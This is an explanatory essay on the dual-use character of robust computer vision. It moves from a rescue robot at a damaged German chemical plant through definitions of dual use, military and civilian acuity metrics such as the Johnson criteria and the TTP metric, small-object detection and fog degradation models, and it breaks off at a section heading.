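# Dual-use risks of robust computer vision: from safety applications to military robots in hard terrain

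## What dual use means for machine vision

Computer vision is the branch of computer science that extracts information from images, such as where a floor ends or whether a shape in the smoke is a person. A vision system is robust if it stays accurate in conditions that differ from those it was trained on. Rescue robots need robustness because they work in dark, dirty and damaged places. Military robots work in similar places, so research that helps one may help the other. Technology with both civilian and military uses is called dual-use.

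A recent emergency in Germany shows what civilian users want from the research. In November 2024 a fire damaged a chemical plant, and two weeks later a highly explosive, shock-sensitive gas was found in one of its reactors. Production stopped, and nobody could safely go within about 200 metres. Feeding an inerting gas into the reactor required turning a valve beside it by at least 45 degrees, which might itself cause a detonation. *Lessons from the Field* (Lichtenfeld, Bark and colleagues, 2026) describes how a task force sent in an uncrewed ground vehicle (UGV) and drove it remotely using its own sensors (teleoperation). The robot's arm was too short to reach the valve safely, so the plant's locksmith shop made an extension with a loop of metal rope at the end, marked with yellow tape to make it visible in poor light.

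The operators had three camera views, from the front, the rear and the gripper. It was late autumn and the building was nearly dark, with debris on the floor and pieces of metal hanging from the ceiling. Even with lamps on the robot and a flashlight on its arm, the short drive to the valve took about ten minutes. A member of the plant's crisis team helped the operators identify the right reactor and valve in the images. A drone was supposed to provide a second viewpoint indoors, but the crew gave up the flight because its radio signal could not get through the building. The robot still opened the valve, and a drone outside read a flowmeter to confirm that the gas was flowing.

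Lichtenfeld and colleagues would have liked depth and thermal images, which would have made hazards easier to spot and helped the operators tell structural debris from things the robot could move. A 3D map, built as the robot drove, would have shown the operators where it was. The team also wanted warnings against collisions and tipping over, and traversability estimation, which estimates whether a particular robot can cross a patch of ground and how difficult that would be. They suspect, but have not yet tested, that standard object detectors would do badly in such a building, because burned and deformed objects are rare in their training images.

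The team had already built a sensor module for this robot, with a laser scanner, depth cameras and thermal cameras, but had to leave it behind. The module needed Wi-Fi, which nobody could set up over that distance in the time available, and its housing would not have withstood corrosive air and firefighting water. The operators could see so little mainly because they lacked a radio link and a sealed housing, and only partly because vision research wasn't good enough. An army that wanted to use the same research would have to solve the same communication and housing problems.

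### From pixels to a decision

*Principles of Robot Autonomy*, a textbook by Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), divides what a robot does into seeing, thinking and acting, in a loop that restarts with each new observation. It notes that this loop resembles the observe-orient-decide-act cycle of military strategy. Computer vision is mostly part of the seeing step.

A colour camera records red, green and blue values for every pixel, and these are usually processed before they reach a neural network. *Hardwired Distributed Processing Units for Inference* (2026) describes these steps for a small detector circuit attached directly to a camera. The circuit turns each pixel grey with the formula (77R + 150G + 29B) / 256, a weighted average in which green counts most. It then averages blocks of eight by eight pixels, which shrinks a picture from 640 by 480 pixels to 80 by 60. Last, it stretches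 the contrast of every frame, because the camera's pictures have low contrast and the network was trained on photographs that use the full range of greys. Smoke and darkness create the same mismatch between camera pictures and training photographs on a larger scale.

The prepared image then goes into the network. In a convolutional network, a common type for images, the basic operation is a small grid of numbers, called a filter, that slides across the picture. At each position the computer multiplies every pixel under the filter by the number lying over it and adds up the results:

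Y(i, j) = Σ X(i+u, j+v) · W(u, v) + b

Here X is the image, W the filter, b a constant, and the sum runs over all positions (u, v) in the filter. Suppose the filter has positive numbers on its left side and matching negative numbers on its right. The products cancel out over a blank wall but not over the vertical edge of a door, where the output is large. Engineers used to write such filters by hand. In a neural network, training sets the numbers, which are called weights. Gammelli and colleagues note that the early layers end up with filters much like the old edge detectors, while filters in later layers look more like objects.

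Training requires examples labelled with the right answers. The network produces an answer for each picture, a formula called the loss scores how wrong it was, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the loss. A common loss for naming objects is −log p, where p is the probability that the network gave to the correct name. If p is 0.9 the loss is about 0.1, and if p is 0.1 it is about 2.3, so confident mistakes add the most to the loss. A narrow task does not need many examples. *A Modular Object Detection System for Humanoid Robots Using YOLO* (2025) used no more than 150 hand-labelled images for each kind of object, including basketballs and arrow markers, and software added rotated, blurred and differently exposed versions. After training, anyone who has the weights can run the network without the photographs.

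A robot's vision system usually outputs a list of detections. Gammelli and colleagues define each one as a triple (b, c, s): a box b around the object, a class c from a fixed list, and a confidence score s between 0 and 1. Someone then has to choose the threshold, the score above which the system reports a detection. *About an Automating Annotation Method for Robot Markers* (2026) explains that a higher threshold means fewer false detections but possibly more misses, and a lower one does the reverse. A rescue team looking for survivors would presumably set it low, because a false alarm wastes only some minutes, while a miss may leave someone to die. If the system were choosing what to shoot at, a false alarm could kill someone. The same model weights serve both uses, and they don't determine where the threshold should be.

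Some newer detectors also have no fixed list of object classes. *Vision-Language Grounded Semantic Navigation for Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2026) uses Grounding DINO, a published model with about 232 million weights, which looks for whatever objects a line of text describes. The software downloads the weights once and stores them, which would take less than a gigabyte at four bytes per weight. The model takes five to ten seconds per image on an ordinary processor, and it sometimes merges several labels into one. But a user can make it look for a new kind of object by typing a new phrase, whereas an older detector had to be retrained on new pictures. The detector's purpose therefore depends much less on the people who trained it, although it may well find the new object less reliably.

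### A narrow and a broad sense

In arms control and export control, dual-use technology means technology with both civilian and military uses. A wider sense covers anything with a good intended use and a possible harmful, unintended one. Righetti and Boulanin (2026), in *Is open robotics innovation a threat to international peace and security?*, adopt the wider sense, taking the wording from the philosopher John Forge. They credit the US Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which advised Congress, with coining the term in the 1990s. But OTA's *Technology and East-West Trade* (1979) already discusses the sale of dual-use technology to the Soviet Union and China, and remarks in passing that "this means virtually all high technology". Reppy, in *Managing Dual-Use Technology in an Age of Uncertainty*, traces the concept to the Cold War and finds that American policy used it for two different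 purposes, to keep advanced technology away from hostile states and to encourage the US military to make more use of civilian technology.

OTA's aside points to a difficulty. If every technology with a conceivable bad use counts as dual-use, the label covers nearly everything and doesn't help anyone make decisions. In *A Note on the Definition of "Dual Use"*, Forge (2009) proposes a narrower definition. An item is dual-use if weapons were not its main purpose and there is either a high enough risk that someone will use it to design or produce a weapon, or a great enough threat that someone will use it in an improvised one. An item's status can therefore change with time and place, as in Forge's example of scissors, which are dual-use between the airport security screen and the baggage claim.

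This definition is too narrow for machine vision. Riebe, Schmid and Reuter (2026), in *Creative Uses of IT*, object that it excludes technology that does harm without being part of a weapon. Surveillance is the obvious example. *ReGraph* (2026) describes a network, built to study how the brain generalises, that recognises what people are doing with their hands. It warns that such a network could also be used for pervasive surveillance or to monitor workers. Neither use involves weapons or an army, so the work is dual-use only in the broad sense.

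Military use is not necessarily misuse, as Righetti and Boulanin say plainly. A robot that carries wounded soldiers out of a ruined street puts rescue technology to military use, and few people would call that a misuse. Forge disagrees, at least about weapons. He counts all weapons innovation as bad, even for national defence by friendly states, and admits that he assumes this without arguing for it in that paper. Readers who share his assumption will find far more to worry about in vision research than readers who do not, even when they agree on the technical facts. It is therefore better to say "military" or "harmful" when one of them is meant, and to keep "dual-use" for the general possibility.

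### Papers, weights, data and machines

Forge distinguishes research, technologies and artefacts. Machine vision is more usefully divided into knowledge, software (including its trained weights), datasets and finished robots.

Anyone who reads the published account of the mission at the German chemical plant can learn which aids a robot needs in a dark and damaged building. That knowledge is permanent, as Forge says of knowing how to make a weapon. Riebe and colleagues report that the Technical University of Darmstadt, which operated the robot, has a civil clause committing its research to peaceful goals and civilian purposes. The clause applies to the university's own aims, so it does not restrict who reads the paper.

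Software and weights take less work to repurpose because they already run. Righetti and Boulanin call a release more "misuse-ready" the less further engineering it needs before it can serve a harmful purpose, and they rank a mature software package well above a theoretical paper. Weights fit awkwardly into Forge's scheme because they are manufactured, like an artefact, but can be copied as freely as knowledge. *ReGraph* addresses the risk of misuse by releasing only research code and weights trained on 33 classes of hand movement, rather than a system ready for use.

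Datasets come earlier in development and attract less notice. Lichtenfeld and colleagues are considering building a dataset of images of burned and broken objects to measure how badly ordinary detectors perform on them. It would help rescue robots, and might also help a detector recognise damaged things on a battlefield, though no one has shown this. Longo (2026), in *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, a study of drone swarms for soldiers and first responders, gives the example of data gathered for disaster mapping that later becomes valuable for national security.

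A finished robot is the easiest of the four to control, because someone has to build it, sell it and ship it. Forge points out that failing to control the supply of an artefact once does not mean failing for good, so losing track of one shipment of robots is a limited failure.

### Moving, observing and targeting

People who say that a military robot "uses computer vision" may mean any of three functions. The robot may use images to move, by working out where the ground is firm and what is in its way. It may use them to observe, which includes finding and tracking people and vehicles. Or it may use them to select a target, which means choosing a particular person or object to attack.

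Writers often fail to distinguish between machine vision used for observing, moving and attacking. The Ploughshares Monitor's *The dilemma of dual-use AI* (2023) reports that Ukraine used computer vision for observation: scanning drone footage, tracking Russian troop movements and identifying suspected war criminals. The same article mentions "navigation aids that are used in selecting targets", which treats a tool for moving as part of a tool for attack. Righetti and Boulanin are more careful when they list vision-based navigation and autonomous targeting as separate capabilities, but they also think it easy to foresee that open navigation software could serve both drone surveillance and drone strikes. It could serve a strike by getting the drone to its destination, but it does not choose whom to strike.

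The functions need different information. To move, a robot mostly needs to know the shape and firmness of the ground, and it can treat a person in its path as an obstacle. To observe, it needs detections, the boxes with classes and scores described above. Selecting a lawful target requires still more information, because a box marked "person" with a score of 0.9 doesn't show whether the person is a soldier, a medic, or someone trying to surrender. In the chemical plant, a person who knew the building made even the choice of valve.

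The line between observing and targeting is probably the easier one to cross. Longo argues that dual use consists largely of capabilities and categories moving from one setting to another, so a classification made for rescue can become an indicator of threat. A system that picks out vulnerable people after an earthquake could help someone else find easy targets. Longo wants casualty-sorting systems to have hard stops that keep them from quietly becoming surveillance or targeting systems. A robot that gets better at climbing over rubble doesn't undergo a comparable change, although it can carry a weapon to more places.

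It is unclear how much of the civilian research transfers to each of these functions and how much a military would have to add. The Ploughshares Monitor notes that experts disagree about how easily armed forces can adapt civilian AI. In 1979, OTA concluded that a definitive estimate of the military risk in selling a dual-use technology was probably impossible, since the risk depends on the buyer's skills, infrastructure and intentions as well as on the technology. A rough estimate may still be good enough to act on, which leaves the question of how researchers should use it when deciding whether, and in what form, to release their papers, code, weights and data.

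## Visual acuity, or how much detail a robot can resolve

Visual acuity is the finest detail that a camera, its display or a vision algorithm can resolve at a given distance. A rescue team needs it to read the warning label on a chemical drum without sending anyone close, and a soldier needs it to tell one vehicle from another. Civilian and military engineers measure it with different charts, but both methods depend on how large an object looks from the camera's position.

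### An eye test for robots

Opticians sometimes test eyesight with the Landolt C, a black ring with a gap in it, and ask the patient which way the gap faces. ASTM International's *Standard Test Method for Evaluating Response Robot Sensing* (E2566, 2017) applies the same test to robots. The robot's camera views one chart from 6 metres and another from 40 centimetres. An operator who sees only the screen reports which of eight directions each gap faces. The score at each distance is the size in millimetres of the smallest feature the operator can make out. Testers run the trial in a lit room and in a dark one, where the robot may use its own lamps. A beam strong enough for the far chart may wash out the near one.

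ASTM International defines the scope of its test as acuity "as displayed to a remote operator or vision algorithm". It counts the lighting, image compression and operator's display as parts of the camera system, so a good lens behind a poor video link scores poorly. A robot that interprets its own images reads QR codes of decreasing size instead of Cs. This is a rather easy test for an algorithm, because QR codes are designed for computers to read. Reading a tiny one shows that enough detail reaches the robot's software, but not that the software could find a hand under rubble.

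The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) led the development of the tests and publishes the charts. Those in its *Standard Test Methods for Response Robots* (2022) include Cs nested five deep, with gaps that shrink from 38 mm to 1.3 mm. A person with normal eyesight can just resolve a 1.8 mm gap from 6 metres. The near test is much easier relative to human eyesight. Resolving the finest gap on one of the charts, 0.63 mm, at 40 centimetres takes only 19 per cent of normal human acuity, so a robot could get a perfect near score and still see far less detail than a person looking at the same object up close.

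A companion test of colour vision, still a draft in 2022, uses a chart of 30 hazard labels, each 100 mm across, chosen and rotated at random. Another draft test, for cameras that point and zoom, adds licence plates, moving objects and warm objects. For thermal cameras, NIST suggests putting a reptile heating pad behind a board with Cs cut out of it. A bomb squad might want to read the licence plate of a suspicious car, and the same ability would help anyone trying to follow a car's owner.

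Jacoff, Virts and Saidi of NIST, in an undated account that covers exercises held in 2015, write that a robot passes if it completes ten repetitions of a task without a fault, twenty with at most one, or thirty with at most three. The aim is to be roughly 80 per cent confident that a robot that passes is at least 80 per cent reliable. A robot that is 80 per cent reliable would complete ten repetitions in a row without a fault about 11 per cent of the time (0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11).

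Military bodies were involved from early on, so this test did not have to be diverted from rescue to military use. Jacoff and colleagues list the Army Research Laboratory, the military research agency DARPA and the Pentagon's organisation against improvised bombs among those that helped to develop, validate or use the tests, alongside civilian bomb squads and the New York fire department. By the time of their account, buyers had used the standards to specify more than $60 million worth of robots for soldiers, bomb squads and hazardous-materials teams. That figure is about a decade old and covers the whole suite, which also tests driving, climbing and gripping. ASTM International also cites the safety and effectiveness of "responders or soldiers" as a reason to use robots. Much of the military work is bomb disposal rather than fighting.

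### Cycles across a tank

The older military method dates from the 1950s, when John Johnson, who worked on night-vision equipment for the US Army, wanted to predict how far away a soldier could tell what he was looking at. *A Survey and Comparison of Various Optical Performance Metrics* (Burgener, 2021) describes his procedure. Johnson moved a target away until an observer could only just perform a task, such as telling a tank from a jeep. He then put a chart of black and white bars into the same view and made the bars finer until the observer could only just separate them. One black bar and one white bar make a cycle, and the number of just-visible cycles that fit across the target is the amount of detail the task needs.

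Sjaardema, Smith and Birch (2015), in *History and Evolution of the Johnson Criteria*, give the results, which Johnson published in 1958. Observers needed about 1.0 cycle across a target to detect that something of military significance was there, 4.0 to recognise its class (a tank or a jeep, say) and 6.4 to identify which member of the class it was. With that many cycles they succeeded half the time. Later researchers at the Army's night-vision laboratory added a formula for other amounts of detail:

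P = (N/N₅₀)ᴱ / (1 + (N/N₅₀)ᴱ), where E = 2.7 + 0.7 (N/N₅₀)

Here N is the number of cycles the observer can resolve across the target, and N₅₀ is the number needed for a 50 per cent chance of success. For recognition, N₅₀ is 4.0. With 8 cycles the predicted chance of recognising the vehicle is about 94 per cent, and with 2 cycles it is about 11 per cent. Doubling the distance to the target halves N, so the chance of success falls steeply over a fairly short distance.

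The criteria describe people looking at pictures, mostly of vehicles, and even for human viewers they vary widely. Sjaardema and colleagues cite a 1983 experiment in which detection took 0.5 cycles against a plain background and 2.5 against a cluttered one. In eight tests with visible-light images, detection took from 0.72 to 11.7 cycles. A 1995 study also found differences between observers, with soldiers tending to react to a possible target and civilians waiting until they were certain. Setting a detector's confidence threshold involves the same choice between reacting to a possible target and waiting for more certainty.

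Digital cameras exposed a deeper fault in Johnson's method, which reduces the whole picture to one number, the fineness of the thinnest bars an observer can see at the target's average contrast. If two cameras can both just show the same thin bars, the method rates them as equal, even if one shows larger shapes much more clearly. *New metric for predicting target acquisition performance* (Vollmerhausen, Jacobs and Driggers, 2004) calls Johnson's criteria "fundamentally flawed" for this reason. A longer Army report, *The Targeting Task Performance (TTP) Metric* (Vollmerhausen and Jacobs, 2004), adds that in a camera with pixels, the thinnest visible bars may indicate little more than how closely the pixels are spaced. Johnson's method also cannot predict the benefit of sharpening an image's edges in software, which modern cameras do routinely.

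The replacement, the Targeting Task Performance metric, takes account of contrast at every level of detail. It starts from an experiment on human vision. Researchers show an observer a striped pattern and reduce the contrast until the stripes disappear, then do the same with wider and narrower stripes. The resulting curve gives the lowest visible contrast for each stripe width. Engineers then raise the curve to allow for the blur and noise of a particular camera and display, and calculate

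V = θ ∫ √(C / T(ξ)) dξ

where θ is the angle that the target spans, C is its contrast with the background, ξ is the fineness of the stripes and T(ξ) is the lowest visible contrast at that fineness. The integral runs over every fineness at which the target's contrast is above the threshold. If the contrast only just reaches the threshold, the square root is 1, and if it is four times the threshold, the square root is 2. Large shapes that stand out clearly therefore raise the score, even when the finest visible detail stays the same. V then takes the place of N in a formula much like the earlier one.

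According to Burgener, observers detect, recognise and identify vehicles half the time at V values of 2, 9 and 13 respectively in the 2013 version of the metric. These values are not comparable with Johnson's 1.0, 4.0 and 6.4, because V adds up visibility over many scales. *Target detection cycle criteria when using the Targeting Task Performance Metric* gives a conversion factor of 2.7 for recognition and identification, but Burgener reports that it is not very accurate. He also notes as a drawback that the new metric's predictions depend more on field tests, whereas engineers could check the older ones against a bar chart in a laboratory.

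The Army's criticism also applies to the civilian test. Vollmerhausen and Jacobs argue that black-on-white symbols cannot show how well someone sees, because real scenes consist largely of small differences in grey. A robot might read every C on the chart and still miss a grey cable on a concrete floor. Fog makes such misses more likely by reducing contrast.

The Army released the report, including its equations, for unlimited distribution. Sjaardema and colleagues describe how the older criteria can help in airport X-ray screening and medical imaging, where people also search images for small but important details. Knowledge about acuity has thus moved in both directions between military and civilian work.

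### A label and a person of the same apparent size

An object's size in an image depends on the angle it spans, which in radians is roughly its width divided by its distance. A hazard label 100 mm wide, seen from 20 metres, spans 0.1/20 = 0.005 radians, or 5 milliradians. A person 0.5 metres wide, seen from 100 metres, spans the same angle (0.5/100), so a camera with enough resolution for either has enough for both.

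A camera with 3,840 pixels spread evenly across a 60-degree view, or about 1,047 milliradians, has 3.7 pixels per milliradian. The label or the person is then about 18 pixels wide. Each cycle needs at least one dark pixel and one light one, so 18 pixels can carry at most 9 cycles. Many neural networks, however, take a smaller picture than the camera produces. If the software shrinks the frame to 640 pixels across, the same label or person is only 3 pixels wide and has at most 1.5 cycles.

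| Width of the picture given to the network | Pixels across the label or person | Cycles | Pixels to process, compared with 640 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 640 | 3.1 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 960 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 2.25 times |
| 2,048 | 9.8 | 4.9 | about 10 times |
| 3,840 | 18.3 | 9.2 | 36 times |

Under Johnson's formula, a person looking at a picture of a vehicle with the same angular size would have nearly an 80 per cent chance of identifying it at 9 cycles and less than a 2 per cent chance at 1.5 cycles. The formula does not predict how a neural network would perform. Burgener warns that counting two pixels per cycle leaves out blur, noise, low contrast and haze, so the real figures would be worse.

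Some systems shrink the picture much further. The small camera-mounted detector circuit works with an image only 80 pixels wide. With a 60-degree camera, the label would cover less than half a pixel in that image. Such a robot can have an excellent camera and still have poor acuity when it acts on its own, even if an operator watching the full video could easily read the label.

### Keeping detail inside the network

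Object detectors still perform poorly on small objects. Researchers score detectors by average precision (AP), which has a maximum of 100 and is high when a detector finds most of the objects with few false alarms. In *Generalized Small Object Detection* (2026), six established detectors scored 74 to 88 on medium-sized objects, 25 to 47 on tiny ones, and 5 to 15 on very tiny ones. The same detector scored highest on both medium and very tiny objects, but its score fell from 88 to 15.

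The simplest remedy is to give the network a larger image. *Shortcut Learning in a Public Grape Disease Dataset* (2026) tested this on photographs of diseased vines, where five detectors had all scored three to four times as high on large objects as on small ones. Raising the input from 640 to 960 pixels improved the score on small objects by a little over one point, a statistically significant gain. The overall score did not change, so a developer who checked only that score would have missed the improvement.

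*Optimizing YOLO27, YOLO26, YOLO11, and YOLOv8 for Fine-Grained Small-Object Detection and Segmentation* (2026) made the same comparison for 15 detectors on orchard images. The detectors improved most consistently on a strict score that counts a box as correct only if it fits the object closely. They did not always find more objects or raise fewer false alarms, and the largest models gained the least. Modest gains are not surprising, because going from 640 to 960 pixels would add only about a pixel and a half to the label in the worked example.

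Larger differences in resolution have larger effects. *When Bigger is Worse* (2026) cites a 2019 study of satellite images by Shermeyer and Van Etten, in which mean AP on a scale from 0 to 1 fell from 0.53 to 0.11 as resolution dropped from 30 centimetres to 4.8 metres per pixel. At 4.8 metres per pixel, a car is about one pixel long. They also used software to enlarge the 30-centimetre images to 15 centimetres per pixel, and detection improved by 13 to 36 per cent even though the satellite had recorded nothing new. Part of the difficulty evidently comes from how networks handle small objects, and better software can reduce that part without a better camera.

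Another remedy is tiling, in which the software cuts the full picture into overlapping pieces, runs the detector on each piece at full detail and merges the results. A frame 3,840 pixels wide needs at least six 640-pixel-wide pieces in each row. The pieces overlap because objects that lie across a cut can appear twice or in halves. *When Does Sliced Inference Pay Off?* (2026) compares tiling with a single pass over a larger picture in seven detectors. The comparison matters for a robot with a small battery because both methods use more computing power. A slow detector may also report an obstacle too late for the robot to avoid it.

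Zooming saves computation by processing only part of the picture in detail. It suits multimodal models, which take both images and text and can answer questions about a scene. *ActiveScope* (2026) finds the region relevant to the question, enlarges it, and gives the model both the enlargement and the original picture. The original is still necessary because a close-up of a label does not show which drum it is on.

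Researchers test visual acuity by asking questions about small details in large images. One common test is HR-Bench, which *MuSEAgent* (2026) describes as measuring detail that models usually lose when software shrinks an image. Half of HR-Bench's 200 questions are about a single object, such as the text on a sign, and half are about several, such as their positions on a map (*Learning Where to Look*, 2026). The larger version uses images about 7,680 pixels wide.

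*LookWise* (2026) measured how much it helps to choose where in an image to look. Its method raised the score of LLaVA, an older open model that accepts only one fixed picture size, by about 10 points on the larger version of HR-Bench and 14 points on a similar test called V*. Qwen2.5-VL, another open model, scored 70 per cent on the larger HR-Bench with the method, 11 points more than without it. Newer models may well do better. The gain for LLaVA is better evidence that choosing where to look helps, because the network's input stayed the same size and only the choice of what to put in it changed.

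### Seeing the gap and reading it wrong

A model can misread an image even when the image has enough pixels. In *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts*, Wasif, Sandhu and Hu (2026) gave eye charts to the consumer versions of Claude, GPT, Grok and Gemini. Most of the charts showed the letter E facing left, right, up or down, in eleven rows of decreasing size. In their fast modes, the models read between 43 per cent (Gemini) and 97 per cent (GPT) of the letters correctly. With more time to reason, Grok improved from 64 to 97 per cent.

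The models' mistakes differ from those of a person with weak eyesight, who reads the large letters at the top of the chart and fails further down. Claude in fast mode got every letter wrong, including the largest, on a chart where they all faced up, and every letter right on a chart where they all faced down. Most of its errors were upward letters that it read as downward. Gemini gave the same answer for every letter on 96 per cent of the charts whose letters all faced one way. An operator who checked it for consistency would therefore have trusted it, although it was wrong more often than right. Wasif and colleagues also found that the same model could do much better or worse depending on whether they used the chat application or the programming interface.

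Psychologists in New Zealand found a similar pattern when they gave ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini tests that neurologists use on stroke patients. The University of Auckland's *Blindspots in AI vision revealed in study* (2026) reports that the models recognised familiar objects very well, even from a bare outline. They did badly when asked whether the gaps in two circles were in the same place, which is close to the task that ASTM sets a robot's operator. Katherine Storrs, the senior researcher, suggests that training images come with plenty of names for objects but few exact descriptions of lines and positions. These systems can therefore recognise an object but misjudge its details, whereas the software behind a conventional camera may fail to identify an object that the camera has captured in full detail.

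Identification also has a narrower meaning in military use than in ordinary speech. Vollmerhausen and Jacobs stress that their metric predicts how well an observer can choose one target from a known set. An observer trained on twelve kinds of tank may pick the right one without knowing who is driving it. Acuity scores don't measure whether an observer can tell who is driving, whether an attack would be lawful, or what the robot should do next. The ASTM test assumes that a remote operator controls everything the robot does, so a good result is not evidence that the robot could work alone.

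Within those limits, acuity is equally useful for any purpose, and ASTM lets each group of users set its own pass mark. A researcher who helps robots read labels at 20 metres has probably also helped them pick out people at 100 metres. An army can also get more detail by buying a longer lens, though, which limits the military value of that help. Narrowing the view from 60 degrees to 6 would put about 180 pixels on the label or the person without any new research, but the robot would see only a tenth of the scene's width and would have to know where to point the camera. Better vision software can search the whole scene for small things at once, which helps in finding both survivors and people who are hiding.

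## Robustness in smoke, fog, dust and darkness

A robust vision system stays accurate when conditions change. A system can have good acuity without being robust. For example, a robot could read the smallest C on a chart in a lit laboratory but fail to find the chart once the room filled with smoke. Engineers use the term "degraded visual environment" for a scene in which smoke, fog, dust, rain, snow or darkness hides detail.

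Testing robustness requires measuring performance in both familiar and new conditions. *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (2026) trains detectors only on clear daytime driving scenes, then tests them in fog, rain, snow and at night. If the training images had included fog, the fog results would not measure how well the detectors handle new conditions.

*FogDrive* (Panwar, Varshney and Patil, 2026) simulated 666 short drives, each in clear air and in three thicknesses of fog. A detector trained on the clear versions had an average precision of 0.69 (out of 1) in clear air and 0.27 in fog with a visibility of 50 metres. Most of the harm came from missed vehicles rather than false alarms, since the share of vehicles it found fell from 62 to 25 per cent, while the share of its reports that were correct fell only from 81 to 69 per cent.

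This suggests that lowering the confidence threshold in bad weather could be an easy remedy. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) examines whether a separate threshold for each kind of weather can recover the missed objects, and how many extra false alarms that would cause. But a lower threshold helps only if the network has responded at least weakly to the object, and thick fog may hide the object completely.

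### How fog removes contrast

Droplets of fog scatter some of an object's light before it reaches the camera, and they also scatter daylight from elsewhere into the lens. A standard model, which goes back to work by Koschmieder in 1924, combines both effects:

I = J·t + A(1 − t), where t = exp(−βd)

Mohamed and Huang (2026) explain the terms in *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection*. I is the brightness the camera records at one pixel, and J is the brightness it would have recorded in clear air. A is the atmospheric light, the glow of the fog. The transmission t is the fraction of the object's light that gets through, d is the distance to the object in metres, and β is larger for thicker fog.

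For a dark point and a light point at the same distance, subtracting one recorded brightness from the other cancels the glow and leaves I₁ − I₂ = (J₁ − J₂)·t, so t is also the fraction of the contrast that survives. Meteorologists define visibility as the distance at which t falls to 0.05, which is about 3/β. Fog with β = 0.03 per metre therefore has a visibility of about 100 metres.

The hazard label at 20 metres and the person at 100 metres each span 5 milliradians, so they look the same size. This fog reduces the label's contrast to exp(−0.6), or about 55 per cent, of its value in clear air, and the person's to exp(−3), or about 5 per cent. Suppose the dark and light parts of both have brightnesses of 0.05 and 0.85 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the fog has a brightness of 0.7. The camera records the label's dark and light parts as 0.34 and 0.78, so the label is easy to read. It records the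 person's as 0.67 and 0.71, a difference of about ten steps on a camera with 256 levels of grey.

| Visibility | β per metre | Contrast left in a label at 20 m | Contrast left in a person at 100 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 m (the thinnest mist that counts as fog) | 0.003 | 94% | 74% |
| 165 m | 0.018 | 70% | 17% |
| 100 m | 0.03 | 55% | 5% |
| 50 m | 0.06 | 30% | 0.2% |

The US Army's Targeting Task Performance metric can be used to estimate how this loss of contrast affects a human observer. The metric adds up the square root of contrast over every level of detail, so cutting contrast to 5 per cent cuts each root to 22 per cent, and the finest details drop out of the sum. A vehicle that scores 13 in clear air, enough for observers to identify it half the time, would score less than 2.9 at 100 metres in this fog, barely enough for them to detect it. At 20 metres, a vehicle with the same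 clear-air score could score up to 9.6, about enough for them to recognise its type.

Fog therefore hinders long-range users the most. A rescue robot inside a building mostly looks at things a few metres away, while a scout or sentry looks for people at 100 metres or more. In clear air, a longer lens makes up for distance, but in this fog, going from 100 to 200 metres also cuts the remaining contrast by a factor of 20. No lens restores that contrast, so fog protects a distant person even if they do nothing to hide.

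The model assumes that the fog is uniform and still, but *SmokeSeer* (Jain, Jong and colleagues, 2025) points out that smoke billows and thins. A robot may therefore see a doorway clearly for a moment and then lose it. Darkness, by contrast, reduces J and A together until the picture contains little except the camera's own noise. A lamp helps in clean air, but in fog or dust it also lights up the particles just in front of the lens, and the glare can blind the camera.

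### Restoring the picture, or training on bad ones

One remedy is to solve the model for the clear picture, J = (I − A(1 − t)) / t, using estimates of A and t made from the foggy picture alone. The dark channel prior, a method from 2009, uses the fact that almost every small patch of a clear photograph has very little of at least one colour. When a patch is bright in all three colours, the method attributes the extra brightness to fog and subtracts it. Dividing by t amplifies the camera's noise along with the signal, by a factor of 1.8 for the label at 20 metres and 20 for the person at 100 metres.

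The alternative is to train the detector on foggy images instead of altering the picture. Panwar and colleagues compared the two approaches using the same type of detector.

| Average precision | Clear air | 165 m visibility | 100 m | 50 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on clear images | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.27 |
| The same detector, after restoring the image with the 2009 method | | 0.63 | 0.56 | 0.44 |
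| Trained on fog of that thickness | | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.65 |

Restoration recovered between a third and a half of the detection performance lost to fog, and training on fog recovered nearly all of it. In the middle fog, the fog-trained detector did slightly better than the ordinary one did in clear air. Panwar and colleagues explain that they had labelled vehicles only out to 100 metres, so every labelled vehicle was still at least faintly visible in that fog, while much of the distracting background was washed out. At 50 metres' visibility, the farther vehicles disappeared, and training on fog could not make them detectable.

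They also fine-tuned a modern restoration network on their own fog. Its pictures were by far the closest to the clear originals, yet the detector did no better with them than with the output of the 2009 method. By one common measure of similarity, the older method made pictures with light and moderate fog less like the originals, but it exaggerated the contrast and outlines that detectors rely on. A restored picture that pleases a human operator may therefore be wrong for a detector, and a robot that serves both might need two versions.

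This comparison probably overstates the benefit of training on fog, because the simulator used the same formula to generate fog for training and testing, and the detector could learn the peculiarities of that formula. The data also contain only cars, vans, trucks and buses, not the people that both rescuers and soldiers look for.

Images of real fog are harder to collect because fog can't be scheduled, and fewer people and cars are on the streets when it comes. Foggy Driving, a well-known set of real foggy driving scenes, has 101 images. Mohamed and Huang therefore wrote software that adds fog to clear photographs. It estimates the distance to every pixel, calculates t for a chosen visibility, and takes the colour of the glow from the most distant parts of the scene. A blue sky would give blue fog, so the software makes the glow grey. It also keeps the glow's brightness within a range measured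 in more than 2,000 real foggy images. In 440 comparisons, people preferred the results to those of an established method 93 per cent of the time.

How realistic the synthetic fog looked to people was again a poor guide to its value for training. Detectors trained first on this fog and then, in the usual way, on real fog did worse than detectors trained on real fog alone, because they kept biases from the synthetic images. Making the second stage change the network ten times faster produced a gain instead, but of at most about 0.012 in mean average precision. That is weak evidence, because the real set had just 1,140 images, divided between training and testing. A more useful result is that variety partly makes up for quantity. A training set with five thicknesses of fog did about as well as a set a third larger with only one.

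Restoration networks can also fail on images unlike their training data. *From Fog Chamber to Aircraft Window* (2026) describes earlier work by Pollak and Menon, who collected 10,067 pairs of foggy and clear pictures. Networks trained on generic synthetic fog failed on these real images, and networks trained on the real pairs did badly with other cameras and scenes unless they were retrained. A fire brigade or army that downloads such a network for a different robot may therefore have to collect new pairs first. Some of these networks also invent plausible details that are not in the picture. An invented doorway could send a robot into a wall, and an invented weapon could lead an armed robot to attack an unarmed person.

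### Reusing pretrained features

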